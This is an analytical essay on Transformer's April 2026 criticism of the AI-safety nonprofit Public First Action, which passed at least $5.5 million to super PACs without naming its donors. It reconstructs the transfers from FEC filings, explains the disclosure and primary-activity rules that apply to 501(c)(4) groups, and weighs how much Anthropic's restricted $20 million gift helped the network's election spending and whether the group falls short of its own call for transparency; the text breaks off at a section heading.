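# Transformer's April 2026 critique of Public First Action's undisclosed super PAC funding

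## US election-money rules and the two AI campaign networks

Public First Action is a US nonprofit that campaigns for safeguards on artificial intelligence. Two former members of Congress lead it: Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. The nonprofit and three super PACs (political committees that may spend without limit on elections) make up the Public First network, which backed candidates of both parties before the 2026 midterm elections. Its main opponent is Leading the Future, a super PAC network funded by technology investors and executives, which favours lighter regulation.

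On 23 April 2026 Transformer, a news publication that covers AI, published *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, which criticised Public First Action as a "dark money" vehicle. The group had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs without naming the donors, though it presses AI companies to be more transparent. Transformer did not accuse the group of breaking the law, and it noted that the arrangement is not uncommon in Washington. The arrangement works because most nonprofits, unlike political committees, do not have to name their donors.

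### What a super PAC may do and must report

A super PAC collects money and spends it on "independent expenditures". These are advertisements and similar messages that openly call for the election or defeat of a federal candidate, and that the committee produces without consulting the candidate or a party. It may accept gifts of any size and spend as much as it likes, but it may not give money to a candidate. (An ordinary political action committee, or PAC, may do that, up to $5,000 per election, and may take no more than $5,000 a year from any one person.)

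*PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) traces super PACs to two court rulings in 2010. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on election spending by corporations and unions. The justices reasoned that such spending carries no risk of favours traded for money if it is not coordinated with a candidate or party. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court held that because independent spending does not corrupt, the government has no anticorruption reason to cap contributions to groups that only spend independently.

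Neither ruling exempted super PACs from disclosure. They must register with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign-finance law, and regularly file public reports of the money they raise and spend. According to *Constitutional Validity of Public Donor Disclosure Requirements for Dark Money Organizations* (Calcagno, 2024), they must report the name, mailing address, occupation and employer of each donor above a $200 threshold.

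Individuals, corporations, unions and other political committees may give unlimited amounts to super PACs, but foreign nationals, national banks, federally chartered corporations and federal contractors may give nothing, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. The ban on contractors matters here because some AI companies hold government contracts. According to the FEC's *Federal government contractors (2024)*, the ban starts when an agency asks for proposals or negotiations begin, whichever comes first, and lasts until the company has finished the work or the talks have ended. It also covers gifts to "any person for any political purpose", so on its face a contractor could not avoid the ban by sending election money through a nonprofit.

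The contractor ban does not cover the personal money of a contractor's officers, employees and shareholders, so an executive may give any amount to a super PAC even though the company may give nothing. Transformer invoked the ban against Leading the Future over a $100,000 gift from an entity tied to the AI search company Perplexity. It could do so because the donor's name was public. Outsiders cannot run the same check on donors whom a nonprofit does not name.

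### What a 501(c)(4) may keep private

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of "social welfare" organisation named after a section of the federal tax code. Its income is exempt from federal income tax, but its donors generally get no tax deduction. Chung (2026), in *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations*, contrasts this type of organisation with the 501(c)(3) charity, whose donors do get a deduction but which may not take part in election campaigns and may lobby only a little. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose and may do some election work. It does not need approval from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to start, but must notify the agency within 60 days of forming.

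Most such groups file an annual return with the IRS, Form 990, which covers their income, spending and officers. The public can read it, but the group generally does not have to disclose its contributors. Until the return is filed, outsiders may not know even the totals. Transformer made this point about another AI nonprofit, Innovation Council Action, in *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*, and added an exception. When a 501(c)(4) spends directly on federal elections, there is a record, because the group must report the advertisements it buys to the FEC, and a PAC that receives its money must disclose the gift.

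The public record does not name the donors on either route. Calcagno writes that when a 501(c)(4) buys election advertisements itself, it must report the spending to the FEC but not the source of the money, unless a donor earmarked it for political purposes. What counts as earmarked is open to argument, and Calcagno gives the example of a gift for get-out-the-vote work.

Public First Action used the other route. Suppose somebody gives $1 million to a 501(c)(4), which gives $1 million to a super PAC, which buys advertising. The super PAC must name the nonprofit as its donor, but the person who supplied the $1 million appears in no FEC report. If that person had given directly to the super PAC, their name and employer would be on the FEC's website. By 2016, the Congressional Research Service had noted in *Super PACs in Federal Elections* that super PACs must report their donors, but that the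 original source of the money may not be disclosed.

The usual name for this is "dark money", which The Intercept (2026) rightly calls a loosely defined term. Calcagno uses it for organisations that take part in elections and need not disclose their donors. Others use it for election spending whose original source nobody has publicly disclosed. The second usage is fairer to a group like Public First Action, because a 501(c)(4) may spend much of its budget on polling, events or lobbying unrelated to elections. Transformer accepts that funding transparency is arguably not vital for such work, but objects to the lack of it for money that such groups pass on to super PACs.

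Calcagno cites an estimate that dark money organisations spent at least $750 million in the 2020 elections. Shaw (2026), in *The shell game donors use to hide their identities*, found that three super PACs aligned with the parties' leaders in Congress took roughly $44 million through affiliated nonprofits in the first quarter of 2026. The $5.5 million in the Public First case is small by comparison.

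### The primary-activity limit

A 501(c)(4) may not make political work its "primary activity", which most people take to mean that it must spend less than half its money on politics. No law contains that figure, and the limit remains uncertain because of how it came about.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reviewed the history of the rules on political activity by 501(c)(4) groups in *Freedom Path, Inc. v. Internal Revenue Service, et al* (2025). The statute requires these groups to operate "exclusively" for social welfare. Under a 1959 Treasury regulation, a group meets that test if it is "primarily" engaged in promoting the common good, but taking part in political campaigns does not count as social welfare. In 1981 the IRS ruled that a 501(c)(4) may do political work as long as it remains primarily engaged in promoting social welfare, although the regulation could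 be read as a ban on campaigning.

In 2015 the head of the IRS remarked that "primarily" permits political spending of "less than 49 percent" of a group's money. This was not a formal rule, and since the 2016 fiscal year Congress has used its spending bills to stop the agency from issuing one. Lawyers tend to be more cautious. The law firm BakerHostetler wrote in *Courts Revisit The Rules For Section 501(c)(4) Political Activity And Exempt Status* (2025) that IRS guidance and past practice point to a ceiling of 40 percent of total spending in a year.

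A 501(c)(4)'s gifts to super PACs count toward its limit on political spending, because super PACs exist only to influence elections. If the limit is half of total spending, a group that gives super PACs $10 million in a year and does no other political work must spend a little over $10 million on other things. If the limit is 40 percent, it must spend $15 million.

In the *Freedom Path* case, which involved a conservative advocacy group, the IRS argued for a limit well below 49 percent but declined to name a number. The judge held in September 2025 that the standards the agency had applied to the group were unconstitutionally vague, but found no acceptable replacement. The dispute was continuing when Transformer published its criticism. In March 2026 ethics groups urged the court to reject both sides' proposed tests as too lax, and on 12 May government lawyers asked it not to set a bright-line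 test, according to Law360's *FREEDOM PATH, INC v. INTERNAL REVENUE SERVICE et al*.

A group that fails the test loses its 501(c)(4) status. The tax cost may be slight, because it can often qualify instead as a political organisation under section 527 of the tax code, which exempts its political income. But a 527 organisation must disclose its donors. The court observed that this is often the more significant consequence, and for a group whose supporters want to stay anonymous it plainly would be. (A 501(c)(4) that spends on elections can also owe a 21 percent tax, but the tax falls on its political spending or its net investment income, whichever is smaller. A group that lives on donations and holds few investments pays little.)

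### When the public sees the reports

Super PACs report on a fixed calendar, and in an election year they can file monthly or quarterly. The table lists the 2026 dates for quarterly filers, taken from the FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports*.

| Report | Covers money received and spent up to | Due |
|---|---|---|
| April quarterly | 31 March | 15 April |
| July quarterly | 30 June | 15 July |
| October quarterly | 30 September | 15 October |
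| Pre-general | 14 October | 22 October |
| Post-general | 23 November | 3 December |
| Year-end | 31 December | 31 January 2027 |

The general election fell on 3 November, so a gift that reached a super PAC on or after 15 October did not have to appear in a regular report until a month after the vote. Under the FEC's *Pre- and Post-General Reports (2026)*, all PACs had to file the post-general report, even if they had been inactive. Quarterly filers had to file the pre-general report only if they had spent money on the election or given to candidates during the first two weeks of October.

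The gap between a gift and its disclosure can be longer during primaries, when parties choose their candidates. A group that files quarterly may not disclose a 1 April gift until 15 July. If it spends on a primary, it must also file a report shortly before that primary, unless it has already reported the activity, but money received after that report's cut-off appears in the next one. Transformer's 23 April article drew on the reports due on 15 April, which covered money raised and spent through the end of March.

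Committees disclose advertising much faster. They must report larger independent expenditures within 48 hours, or within 24 hours close to an election, and the FEC's *Dates and deadlines* lists these reports separately from the quarterly ones. The reports show which committee paid for an advertisement and which candidate it was meant to help or hurt, but not who funded the committee.

Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* describes how this worked in a Colorado race. The day after the vote, public records showed $2 million of advertising by a super PAC outside the Public First network, but not yet the $2 million that Public First Action had sent it.

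Prompt reporting would not solve the problem Transformer raised in April, though, because when the money comes from a 501(c)(4), the report lists only the nonprofit's name.

### The two networks in April 2026

Leading the Future started in August 2025. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, argue for rapid AI development and a single national framework of light regulation, citing economic security and competition with China. Most of its money comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the firm's founders, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The network's central organisation is a super PAC, so these donors appear in its FEC reports.

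Public First Action launched in late 2025 in response to Leading the Future. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* described the network early on, when AI safety advocates were planning to "retaliate" with a 501(c)(4) and two super PACs of their own. Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans. By April 2026 the network also had a bipartisan super PAC, Public First PAC. Public First Action says its mission is to educate Americans about AI and advance a policy agenda that supports safeguards.

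Leading the Future also has separate affiliates for each party. The Intercept suggested that such splits may benefit AI and cryptocurrency groups by obscuring where the money ultimately comes from and by attracting donors who want to help only one party.

The two networks differ in size, but their published figures are not directly comparable. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reported on 16 April that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million since their launch, and that the main super PAC had roughly $51 million in hand. Carson, who leads Public First Action, said it had more than $50 million in hand. The super PAC's cash figure comes from an FEC filing, but outsiders had no filing to check Carson's figure against.

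The three super PACs in the Public First network held far less at the end of March. Defending Our Values PAC had about $1.3 million, Jobs and Democracy PAC about $1 million and Public First PAC just under $500,000. If Carson's figure is right, nearly all of the network's cash was in the nonprofit, the one part that does not have to name its donors. The nonprofit's only publicly known donor was the AI company Anthropic, which had given $20 million on the condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections.

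## How money moves through the Public First network

Donors can give to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors, or to one of the network's three super PACs, which must name theirs. The nonprofit can then give to any of the super PACs, and the super PACs can give to each other. These transfers make the network's money hard to follow and to count correctly.

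### From the donor to the advertisement

The nonprofit's leaders also head two of the super PACs. Carson heads Jobs and Democracy PAC and Stewart heads Defending Our Values PAC, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page on a website that tracks industry money in elections. When the nonprofit gives to either committee, the money goes to a group run by one of its own leaders.

Defending Our Values PAC registered with the FEC on 25 November 2025, and Public First PAC registered on 12 December. Public First Action made its first recorded gift, $50,000 to Defending Our Values, on 24 December. Much larger gifts to all three committees followed in the second half of February.

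Two of the super PACs buy advertising. Public First PAC had bought none by the start of December 2026, according to Transformer's *Public First*, a page of the publication's campaign-finance tracker. It collects money and passes it on. Its accounts for early 2026 are simple enough to follow almost to the dollar, by taking the second-quarter figures in Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) away from the totals for the year to date:

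| Public First PAC, January to March 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| From Public First Action | $1,000,000 |
| From Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at UC Berkeley | $500,000 |
| From small donors | $300 |
| To Jobs and Democracy PAC | −$740,000 |
| To Defending Our Values PAC | −$300,000 |
| Running costs | −$14,458 |
| Left at the end of March | $445,842 |

The committee sent $1,040,000 to its sister committees, but Cohen and the small donors supplied only $500,300. At least $539,700 of that money must therefore have come from the nonprofit, whose donors aren't named in any FEC report.

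That money took the longest route in the network. A donor gave to the nonprofit, the nonprofit gave to Public First PAC, and Public First PAC gave to one of the partisan committees, which bought advertising. Somebody who looked up Jobs and Democracy PAC would find Public First PAC listed as a donor. Public First PAC's own report lists Cohen and the nonprofit as donors, but it doesn't list the nonprofit's own donors.

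Most of the money moved by the shorter route, which skips Public First PAC. A few people also gave directly to the partisan committees. The filings due on 15 April listed six individual donors across the three super PACs, including Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren, who both work at Anthropic. Cohen's gift was the largest.

### Why the committees' totals count some money twice

A super PAC has to report everything it receives, including money from another super PAC. The nonprofit gave $1 million to Public First PAC, which then gave $740,000 to Jobs and Democracy PAC. The second transfer added $740,000 to Jobs and Democracy PAC's receipts but brought no new money into the network. Adding up the three committees' receipts for the first quarter therefore overstates the money that came in from outside by $1.04 million.

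Adding the committees' receipts together counts money transferred between them twice, so the error grows with every internal transfer. By 30 September the three committees had reported raising $20.74 million, $8.41 million and $4.91 million, a total of $34.06 million. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* lists $4.05 million from Public First PAC among that committee's receipts, and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* lists another $300,000. Without those transfers, the total is about $29.7 million.

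Citation Needed seems to have avoided the problem. Its total for the network, $12.9 million at the time of its count, includes only $2.9 million for Jobs and Democracy PAC. That is roughly the sum of the nonprofit's early gifts and the committee's outside donations, excluding the money from Public First PAC.

The same double counting happens one level up, because the nonprofit's fundraising total already includes whatever it later gives to the super PACs. Adding Carson's $50 million to the super PACs' receipts would count those gifts twice. Leading the Future's totals can be inflated in the same way, since Axios found that its main super PAC sent $13 million to affiliated groups in the first quarter. "Total spent" can also mislead, because a gift to a sister committee counts as spending. Public First PAC had "spent" $4.43 million by the end of September without buying an advertisement. Independent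 expenditures are the cleanest measure of election activity because they exclude internal transfers.

Receipts also include some things that are not donations of cash. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026) explains two of the apparent discrepancies that the FEC had asked about in one of the committee's reports. The first involved donated production work for an advertisement supporting Bob Brooks, a Democratic candidate. The FEC's filing software recorded the value of that work as both a contribution and an expense, though no money had changed hands. The second involved an advertising firm's full refund of a payment. The committee entered the refund on a line that counts toward total receipts, although the money was its own.

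### Rebuilding the $5.5 million

Transformer did not show how it calculated its figure of "at least $5.5m", but the figure can be reconstructed from Citation Needed's list of transfers. The list gives dates and amounts, and the recipients below come from matching those amounts to what each committee received.

| Date | Amount from Public First Action | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2025 | $50,000 | Defending Our Values PAC |
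| 17 February 2026 | $650,000 | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| 17 February 2026 | $350,000 | Defending Our Values PAC |
| 23 February 2026 | $1,500,000 | One of the two partisan PACs |
| 24 February 2026 | $1,500,000 | The other partisan PAC |
| 24 February 2026 | $500,000 | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| 24 February 2026 | $1,000,000 | Public First PAC |
| Total | $5,550,000 | |

The gifts made in 2026 come to exactly $5.5 million. Transformer may have added up only the first-quarter filings, which would not include the December gift, or it may have rounded down. The figure is correct either way. It also avoids the double counting described above, because it covers only what the nonprofit gave directly to super PACs. Adding the $1.04 million that Public First PAC passed on would have given an incorrect total of $6.59 million.

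The total consists of $2.65 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, $1.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC and $1 million to Public First PAC. FEC data support all three amounts, though some more clearly than others.

The Public First PAC figure matches exactly. The committee reported $1,000,000 in "other federal receipts" from January through June and none in the second quarter, so the whole sum arrived between January and March. Transformer's tracker, which links to the FEC filings, has an entry for $2.65 million from the nonprofit to Jobs and Democracy PAC. The only amounts in the list that add up to that are $1.5 million, $650,000 and $500,000.

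The figures for Defending Our Values PAC differ slightly. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which runs to 3 June, lists $4,866,483.90 in "other federal receipts" for the year. Citation Needed's list includes a $3 million transfer on 16 April, too late for Transformer's calculation. Subtracting that transfer leaves $1,866,483.90, which is $16,483.90 more than the $1.85 million in the list for January to March. The extra money probably came from the nonprofit too, since Transformer's tracker attributes $4.87 million to it, but it could have arrived after March. The difference is too small to affect the argument, and if the money arrived by the end of March, it would make "at least" more accurate.

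The nonprofit's money is easy to miss in these filings. Both committees reported it under "other federal receipts" rather than "contributions", although the FEC's form gives dividends and interest as examples of such receipts. For the year to 3 June, Defending Our Values PAC reported $461,000 in total contributions and more than ten times as much in other federal receipts. The nonprofit's name also varies from filing to filing ("Public First Action", "Public First Action Inc", "Public First Action, Inc"), so the trackers list it as two or more donors. For this reason, Citation Needed's list shows the $1 million gift to Public First PAC separately from the nonprofit's other $4.55 million.

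The transfers appear in public filings, and Transformer found them within about a week of the filing deadline. But calculating the total requires several documents and some subtraction, and the filings identify the donor only as "Public First Action".

### Anthropic's $20 million and the condition on it

Until mid-April, most observers thought Anthropic was behind that name. Anthropic had announced its gift on 12 February, and the coverage treated it as election money. Bloomberg Law, for example, ran the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The Washington Post, Transformer and many other outlets made the same assumption.

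When Anthropic (2026) announced its donation to Public First Action, it wrote that the nonprofit would support public education about AI and promote safeguards, but did not mention a ban on election use. It also complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side, and described Public First Action as working to fill a gap. Leading the Future was by then planning to spend $125 million on the midterms, so a reader could reasonably but mistakenly conclude that Anthropic was funding election spending to counter it.

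Transformer learned otherwise when it asked about a different matter, the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. The Defense Department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Months before the gift, the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* described how a contractor might get around the ban by giving through Carson's planned nonprofit. Craig Holman, a campaign finance lobbyist for the advocacy group Public Citizen, told the newspaper that earmarking such a gift for a super PAC would still break the law, but that the FEC tends to overlook indirect violations. Neither Carson nor a spokesperson would promise to refuse Anthropic's money.

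In April, Transformer asked whether the donation complied with the contractor rules. A spokesperson answered that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections" and that the gift was exclusively for the nonprofit's work of educating the public on AI policy and promoting safe and responsible AI. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported the answer and added that neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had disclosed the restriction before.

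The condition kept the money away from the super PACs, whereas the earmark Holman described would have directed it to them. Anthropic did not cite the contractor ban as the reason in its answer, but the ban is the obvious reason for the condition.

Public First Action was less forthcoming. In February, Carson had told the New York Times that his group had raised nearly $50 million. Transformer asked its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, whether that meant the nonprofit or the super PACs. He did not answer. He also did not give a current total for any of the groups or say what share of the nonprofit's contributions it could spend on elections. An outsider would need that share more than any other figure to judge the network's electoral strength.

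Transformer thought the confusion had probably helped the group. With Anthropic apparently behind it, the network looked like a credible match for Leading the Future, which might have encouraged politicians to support regulation and other donors to contribute. After the disclosure, Transformer called the group "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger". Transformer was guessing how politicians and donors had reacted, and it did not quote any who had relied on the mistaken belief. The guess is reasonable, though, and neither Anthropic nor the nonprofit had corrected the coverage in two months.

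The assumption that Anthropic funded the super PACs persisted after the correction. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation*, published in late September 2026, counted Anthropic among donors that had together given over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups to help elect sympathetic candidates. Citation Needed calls Public First PAC "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic". The filings show money from Anthropic's employees, most of it given after April, and none from the company.

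The evidence that Anthropic's gifts could not go to elections rests on the company's word. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, also reported the restriction, but he linked to Anthropic's announcement. In April the company mentioned federal elections. In July, when it announced a second donation, Anthropic (2026) wrote that neither gift could be used for federal, state or local elections. The April statement may have been shorthand, or the terms may have become stricter. The difference does not matter for the $5.5 million, since all three committees are federal super PACs.

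A contractor that falsely claimed such a restriction would be taking a legal risk, but past enforcement suggests not a large one. The Washington Examiner reported that the FEC fined one contractor $56,000 over a $300,000 gift to a super PAC. The better reason to believe Anthropic is that the claim was awkward to make, because it made the company's gift look less useful to its allies and drew attention to two months of uncorrected news stories.

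### Who the money came from, by elimination

When Transformer published the restriction, the three super PACs had disclosed $3.48 million of election spending, but the available filings showed only one $50,000 gift from the nonprofit Public First Action. This left it unclear who had funded the spending. Quarterly filings that arrived that week partly answered the question by showing that most of the money had come from Public First Action.

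On 23 April Transformer concluded that the $5.5 million the nonprofit gave to super PACs came from donors other than Anthropic, because super PACs exist to influence federal elections and Anthropic's money could not be used for that.

The reasoning is sound if the restriction was real, the nonprofit obeyed it, and the nonprofit had at least $5.55 million of other money by 24 February. The last condition seems likely. If Carson's figure of nearly $50 million described the nonprofit's own fundraising and included Anthropic's gift, other donors had given nearly $30 million by then. Later figures also support this. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that by 30 June the group said it had raised more than $80 million, of which only $20 million came from Anthropic. These totals come from the group itself.

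The transfer dates are only weak evidence that Anthropic's money went to the super PACs. Apart from $50,000 in December, every transfer took place between 17 and 24 February, starting five days after Anthropic announced its gift. But Defending Our Values PAC spent heavily on House primaries in Texas, and Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1.6 million to support Valerie Foushee in North Carolina. Both states voted on 3 March, so any group that wanted to advertise there needed its money in February. The dates also fit the possibility that Anthropic's gift made the nonprofit more willing to give the super PACs other donors' money.

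Ruling out some possible donors does not show who gave the $5.55 million. The money could have come from one donor or several hundred. They could be technology investors, foundations, wealthy supporters of AI safety or people with no link to the industry.

The undisclosed donors could also be people from Anthropic. The restriction applied to the company's gift, not to the personal money of its executives and staff. Before the network launched, the New York Times reported that Anthropic executives would probably donate to it. Some employees gave openly to the super PACs, and the public record doesn't rule out that they or their colleagues also gave to the nonprofit. Saying that the money wasn't Anthropic's therefore excludes only the company's own funds and leaves open how much came from people with a stake in the company.

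Transformer overstated what it knew when it wrote that these donors "have declined to expose their identity", because it had not spoken to them. Donors to a 501(c)(4) are anonymous by default and do not have to request it. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors as a matter of general policy, which does not show what each donor wanted. Some may have insisted on anonymity. Others may have given to the nonprofit because it asked them, or because they cared mainly about its policy work, without knowing that part of their money would go to a super PAC.

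### Whether restricted money still helps in elections

One objection to treating Anthropic's gift as separate from the election campaign is that money is interchangeable. If Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's polling, events and policy advertisements, the nonprofit can send other donors' money to super PACs instead of spending it on that work.

The objection is stronger for a 501(c)(4) than for most organisations because its political work is limited relative to its other spending. The more it spends on other things, the more it may spend on politics. Suppose that Public First Action has $30 million from donors who set no conditions, that it spends everything within one year, and that the law allows it to spend up to half on politics. (The $30 million is an assumption, roughly what remains of Carson's February figure after Anthropic's gift.) That alone would allow about $15 million of political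 spending. If Anthropic adds $20 million and all of it goes to public education, total spending rises to $50 million and the ceiling to about $25 million. The nonprofit can pay the whole $25 million out of the other donors' money and use their remaining $5 million for education.

Anthropic's money has not touched an election, and yet the group can legally spend $10 million more on elections than before. Under the 40 percent limit that more cautious lawyers prefer, the effect is a little smaller:

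| Illustration: limit on political spending | $30 million of other money alone | With $20 million of restricted money added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | $15 million | $25 million | $10 million |
| 40 percent | $12 million | $20 million | $8 million |

If a group has U dollars of unrestricted money and R dollars of restricted money, and may spend a share p of the total on politics, its political spending is limited to the smaller of p × (U + R) and U. Each restricted dollar raises the limit by p dollars until the limit reaches U. With a 50 percent share and $30 million of unrestricted money, that happens when restricted gifts also reach $30 million. Further restricted gifts don't raise the limit, because the group has no more unrestricted money to spend on politics.

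In this illustration, the condition Anthropic attached to its $20 million does not reduce what the network can spend on elections, which Transformer's "paper tiger" remark overlooks. Without the condition, total spending would still be $50 million and the ceiling would still be $25 million, because the tax rules would have kept half of the money out of politics anyway. The condition would reduce election spending only if other donors had given less than $20 million. Transformer was right that money in a 501(c)(4) is weaker than money in a super PAC. A donor who gives $20 million directly to a super PAC adds $20 million to its election budget, while Anthropic's gift adds at most $10 million in the illustration. But most of that weakness comes from the type of organisation Anthropic gave to, and little from the condition it set.

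Restricted money can raise the ceiling on a group's political spending, but this helps only if the group would otherwise hit the lower ceiling. The objection is therefore weaker for the period up to April. To give $5.55 million to super PACs, with no other political spending, Public First Action had to spend at least $5.55 million on other things during the year under a 50 percent limit, or about $8.3 million under a 40 percent limit. If it had close to $30 million from other donors, it could do either without Anthropic's money. The ceiling mattered more later in the year, when the transfers were several times larger.

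The simpler version of the objection is that Anthropic's gift covers costs that other donors would otherwise have covered. The gift freed as much as $20 million for other uses if the nonprofit would have run the same educational programme without it, but little or nothing if the nonprofit built a larger programme because Anthropic paid for one. The actual amount is probably somewhere in between. The nonprofit's annual tax return should eventually show how much it spent, but not how much it would have budgeted without the gift.

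Restricted money can also bring political benefits without being moved between budgets, because some ads that help politicians may count as education rather than electioneering. Public First Action ran an ad telling viewers that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking them to call and urge him to stand strong for AI safeguards. As Transformer pointed out, the ad does not necessarily count as political activity under the IRS's definition, because it does not directly tell anyone how to vote, though a politician would presumably still welcome it. If it counts as education, it also helps raise the limit on openly political spending.

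Under federal election law, some advertisements of this kind are "electioneering communications", meaning broadcast, cable or satellite messages that name a federal candidate, reach the relevant voters and run within a set period before an election, whether or not they ask for a vote. The FEC's profile of the nonprofit, *Public First Action Inc*, lists it as a filer of that type. Whether Anthropic's condition rules out paying for such messages depends on how the two organisations read the word "influence", and neither has explained that publicly. Transformer did not report whose money paid for the Gottheimer advertisement.

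The objection is partly right. Anthropic's gift very likely strengthened the whole organisation, and it could free up other money for election spending even if none of the gift reached a super PAC. A voter who wants to know which companies help the network's electoral work should therefore still consider Anthropic, despite the restriction. But however much Anthropic's gift helped free up the $5.55 million, that money came from other donors, whose names are still missing from the record.

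## Transformer's argument that the donors should be named

Transformer's case against Public First Action does not depend on the exact sum. The complaint would be the same if the amount were much smaller: a group that wants AI companies to open themselves to public inspection won't say who pays for its own election work. Step by step, the argument in Transformer's 23 April article runs like this:

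1. Campaign finance law makes super PACs name their donors so that voters can know who is trying to sway them.
2. When money reaches a super PAC through a 501(c)(4), voters learn only the nonprofit's name, which defeats the purpose of the law.
3. Public First Action sent at least $5.5 million to super PACs in this way.
4. The group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue.
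5. A group that demands transparency from others should meet a similar standard itself.
6. Public First Action should therefore be more open about whose money it passed on.

Much of this argument would apply to any nonprofit that funds super PACs, but Transformer also charges that Public First Action falls short of its own principle.

### What voters lose without the names

A donor's name helps voters work out what an advertisement's backers may want from the winner. The advertisement often doesn't reveal this, and neither do committee names like "Jobs and Democracy" and "Defending Our Values", which don't mention AI. Campaign Legal Center argues that super PAC spending can decide who is able to mount a viable campaign, who wins a close race and, after the election, whether the new officeholder supports a bill that the backers oppose.

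A voter who looks up one of the committees can find out that it supports AI safeguards. The donors' names would also show whether the people paying stand to gain from those safeguards. Citation Needed notes that critics suspect Anthropic of pushing policies that would benefit its business. Anthropic denied this in its February announcement, writing that effective AI governance means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". A voter trying to judge between those views would want to know how much of the network's election money came from Anthropic's staff and investors and how much from people with no stake in the company, but can't find this out for the $5.5 million.

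Many groups besides Public First Action use this route. A week before the November election, Political Wire's *Super PACs Still Awash in ‘Dark Money’* (2026) quoted a Washington Sun report that super PACs close to the parties' congressional leaders had disclosed record donations from affiliated dark money groups. According to the newspaper, the origins of hundreds of millions of dollars were obscured. Those sums support Transformer's point about the law, because a disclosure rule does little if the largest players can avoid it by passing money through one more organisation.

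Transformer objects to secrecy only for the money that went to super PACs. That distinction is sensible but hard to apply after the fact. If several hundred people pay into one account and the nonprofit sends a fifth of the total to super PACs, it may be impossible to tell whose money it sent. The nonprofit would have to name everyone whose gifts it could have used for those contributions, including people who cared only about its policy work.

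Disclosure is easier to arrange for future gifts. The nonprofit could keep election money in a separate account and warn donors to that account that it will publish their names. Or it could ask anyone who wants to influence elections to give directly to the super PACs, as six people had already done by April. Transformer did not say which of these would satisfy it.

### Whether Public First Action breaks its own principle

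Transparency is near the top of the group's agenda. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) listed more public visibility into AI companies first among the group's priorities. Anthropic's announcement also listed transparency first, saying the group would press for "AI model transparency safeguards" that let the public see whether frontier companies, those building the most advanced systems, are managing risks responsibly. Anthropic added that it thinks such rules should cover only the developers of the most powerful models.

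Taken literally, this is a demand that a handful of companies publish safety information. It doesn't concern campaign money, so a group could consistently support it in full while keeping its own donors secret.

Transformer concedes that the potential downside of opaque AI development is "very different from undisclosed campaign contributions". Openness about AI models helps the public judge whether a system is dangerous, possibly even to human survival, while openness about donors helps prevent corruption and shows who is influencing elections. Transformer also grants that Public First Action is trying to prevent AI risk, not to clean up American politics. But it argues that in both cases, required transparency gives the public a way to audit and criticise what an organisation is doing.

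That answer is good because it is based on the reason for disclosure rather than the particular rules. An AI company should have to publish how it handles risks, even if it handles them well, because it has an interest in how its work is judged and the public shouldn't have to take its word. Public First Action also asks the public to take its word. Its spokesperson told Transformer that the group was working to "elevate the American public's call for AI safeguards". A list of donors would let outsiders check how much of the money behind that call comes from the public at large and how much comes from a few wealthy people.

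Outsiders could audit a super PAC's donor list much as they audit an AI company's published safety plan, which they can compare with what the company does to point out broken promises. Reporters can check the list for government contractors and other banned sources, as Transformer did with the Perplexity gift to Leading the Future, and can compare the donors' business interests with the committee's positions.

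A hidden flaw in a powerful AI system might lead to a disaster, while a hidden donor leaves some voters less well informed. This difference in harm is a reason to put heavier duties on AI companies than on political donors, but it does not show that donors should have no duties.

Public First Action could give a better reply, that supporting a rule for everyone does not oblige anyone to follow it alone. A person can campaign for higher taxes without sending the government extra money. The group wants laws that would bind all the leading AI companies, partly because a company that became more transparent on its own might lose ground to rivals that didn't. It could take the same view of election money and try to change the law for everyone, while doing what current law allows until then.

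The reply is only partly convincing. Donor disclosure is not among the priorities that Anthropic listed for Public First Action, so the group can't easily claim that it wants disclosure and is waiting for a fair rule. Leading the Future's main super PAC also names its donors already, so Public First Action would not have been the only one to do so.

Public First Action also cannot rely heavily on the defence that its arrangement is legal and common. An AI company that withheld its safety tests could have said the same wherever no law required it to publish them. The group's backers want new laws because they did not think that defence was good enough.

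On balance, Transformer's charge holds in a limited form. Public First Action has a good reason for wanting AI companies to be open but has not applied that reason to itself. It has not contradicted its stated policy or lied about its practice, so Transformer's word "ironic" is about right and "hypocritical" would be too strong.

Transformer made a similar but less convincing charge against the network's donors. It noted that the publicly named donors come from AI safety circles and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. These communities, it wrote, place great emphasis on "transparency, radical candor, and intensive discourse", so one would expect the donors to want more openness from the group. But being frank in an argument is different from publishing one's donations. The six people Transformer had in mind had also given openly,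 so they had already met the standard. Nobody outside the group knew what community the anonymous donors belonged to.

### What the charge says about the group's credibility

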